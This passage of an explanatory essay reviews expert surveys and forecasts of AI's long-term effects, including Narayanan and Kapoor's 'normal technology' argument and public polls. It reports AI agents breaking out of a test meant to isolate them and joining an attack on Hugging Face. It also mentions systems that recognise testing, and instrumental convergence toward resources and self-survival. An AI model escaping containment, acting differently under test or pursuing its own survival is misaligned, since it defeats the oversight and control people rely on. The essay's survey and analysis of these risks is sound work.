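The response rate was 10%, so the researchers who replied could differ from those who didn't. In 2022 the survey team tried to avoid attracting worried people by leaving AI risk out of the invitation and, in the final round, paying respondents $50. In the peer-reviewed paper on the 2023 wave, Korzekwa and co-authors found that most groups of researchers had responded at similar rates. That check covers characteristics such as career stage, but it can't directly compare respondents' opinions with non-respondents'. Portfolio adds that the 2024 wave probably included too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which now publish less.

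Knowing how to build AI systems doesn't make someone good at forecasting their effect on civilisation. A commenter on the forum post *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* points out that very few respondents had thought at length about AI's long-term effects, as the preprint emphasises. Their answers about timing also depend on wording. In the 2024 wave, the combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2042 of HLMI, meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people, but a 50% chance of automating every occupation only by 2098. Such machines could presumably do every job, so the 56-year gap is hard to explain.

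Answers about extinction have been steadier. AI Impacts' *FAQ* reports that four differently worded questions in 2023 produced medians of 5%, 5%, 5% and 10%. This makes it less likely that the result came from the wording of one question, though people can give consistent answers about something they know little about.

### The case for an ordinary future

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, have made the most developed case for a middling future. In their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they object that both utopian and dystopian forecasts treat AI as something like a separate species. They expect AI to change the world over decades, about as much as electricity or the internet did, with people remaining in control.

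On speed, Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish the invention of new methods from the development of products and the spread of those products through the economy. Researchers may invent methods rapidly while products spread slowly. Electric power did little for productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central generating station, because factory owners had to redesign their buildings and reorganise the work before they gained much. Where mistakes are dangerous, as in medicine, Narayanan and Kapoor expect regulators and cautious employers to slow adoption further.

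They also answer the paperclip argument. They argue that a system will have to do well at less important tasks before anyone gives it serious power, and that a system that took its instructions absurdly literally would fail at those tasks. Companies can also restrict what a system can reach, monitor it and build in ways to stop it. This reply is persuasive for systems that are merely clumsy, but weaker for a system that recognises when it is being tested or, as Yudkowsky warned, has too few options during the test to do anything strange.

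In late 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote a joint article with the forecasters behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI research accelerates and may end in human extinction. Both sides agreed that AI will remain a normal technology until much more general systems arrive, and that such systems would not be normal if people built and deployed them soon. Much of their disagreement is therefore about when such systems will arrive. This makes the essay hard to compare with the AI Impacts question, whose respondents have to assume that machines already outperform people at everything.

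AI progress in 2026 has challenged the essay's claim about control more than its claim about slow adoption. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that in July about 700 OpenAI agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, although the test they were taking was supposed to isolate them. A defender of the essay could reply that people discovered and contained the attack, and that the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI then called for slower development, which is how institutions are meant to adapt. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, thinks these calls are inadequate because the companies could stop on their own.

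Capabilities have also improved quickly. In April 2026, the best model could complete, with 80% reliability, tasks that take a skilled person 1.5 hours, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The median expert expected the task length to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. Narayanan and Kapoor can accept such figures because they expect AI to do well on benchmarks long before businesses reorganise around it.

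Expert forecasts of adoption and growth are more moderate. Portfolio reports that the median expert on one panel expects generative AI to assist with 18% of working hours in the United States by 2030. *Expert survey sees higher GDP growth, job losses from AI* (Chivers, 2026) describes another survey, in which even the fastest scenarios had economic growth rising only to levels last seen around the Second World War. That would be an enormous change, but one with historical precedent. Both surveys cover only the next few years, so the long run remains open.

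### Other polls and forecasts

Few other surveys separate good, middling and bad outcomes, but a Cybernews poll of 103 AI researchers in October 2026 did. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 48.5% expected a very good or fairly good long-term effect on humanity, 19.4% a somewhat negative one and 9.7% an extremely negative one. Each person chose a single answer, so someone who thought both utopia and dystopia were plausible could not say so.

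The public is more pessimistic than the experts. In a 2025 survey by the Pew Research Center, 56% of AI experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of American adults. In a September 2026 Politico poll of 2,064 American adults, 17% thought it almost certain that AI will destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one, according to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026). 72news.ru's *Опрос Politico показал опасения американцев перед искусственным интеллектом* reports that 15% saw a very small risk and 7% none. The poll took place days after a widely reported resignation at Anthropic, which may have increased respondents' concern, and it had no matching question about how good the outcome might be.

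Researchers' personal estimates also leave open whether the future would be wonderful or ordinary if humanity survived. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic puts the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade above 10%, as reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026), and Irving puts the chance of extinction at about half. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute objects in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that scientific claims have to be falsifiable, while such predictions offer few details to check.

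Some alarming figures refer to outcomes much milder than extinction. In a study by MIT FutureTech, 272 experts judged 18 of 24 AI risks more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030 if nobody took further action. But according to GlobeNewswire's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026), catastrophe meant over a million deaths, over $100 billion in financial losses, or comparable harm, so a severe financial crisis would qualify. When rating severity, the experts spread their probability over both the middle of the scale and its catastrophic end, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*. IDM also reports an estimate from an earlier forecasting tournament of about a 3% chance of human extinction from AI this century.

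In *Introducing LEAP*, another panel of experts predicted what share of the panel would say that a slow, moderate or rapid scenario was the closest match to AI progress by 2030. The figure for the rapid scenario was 23%. Some readers took this as the probability of rapid progress, and critics pointed out the mistake. The question also concerns only speed, and rapid progress could lead to a good future or a bad one.

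### Whether optimisation is the reason

Survey respondents may give the same probability of extinction for different reasons. In the 2024 wave, 83% of researchers reported substantial or extreme concern about AI making false information easier to spread, around 70% about dangerous groups gaining powerful tools such as engineered viruses, and 46% about a very powerful AI with badly set goals. Someone who gives a 10% chance of extinction may therefore be thinking of terrorists rather than a maximiser. In a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, only 3% named existential risk as their main concern in a free-text answer.

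The 2016 wave came closest to asking about optimisation. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* reports that respondents read an excerpt from the Edge.org comment in which Russell warned about neglected variables, then judged whether his argument identified an important problem. About 70% thought the problem at least moderately important, but only 5% placed it among the most important in the field. A researcher could accept Russell's argument and still expect people to solve the problem in time. Respondents were more doubtful about an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve AI. Such an explosion would make it easier for one system to take control. Half thought the argument for it was probably wrong, and 29% thought it was probably right.

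In a survey of 111 AI experts, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with very different goals would all seek things like resources and their own survival. The experts' opinions fell into two clusters, one treating AI as a controllable tool and the other as an uncontrollable agent. Their disagreement over how AI will turn out may therefore start with different views of what AI is.
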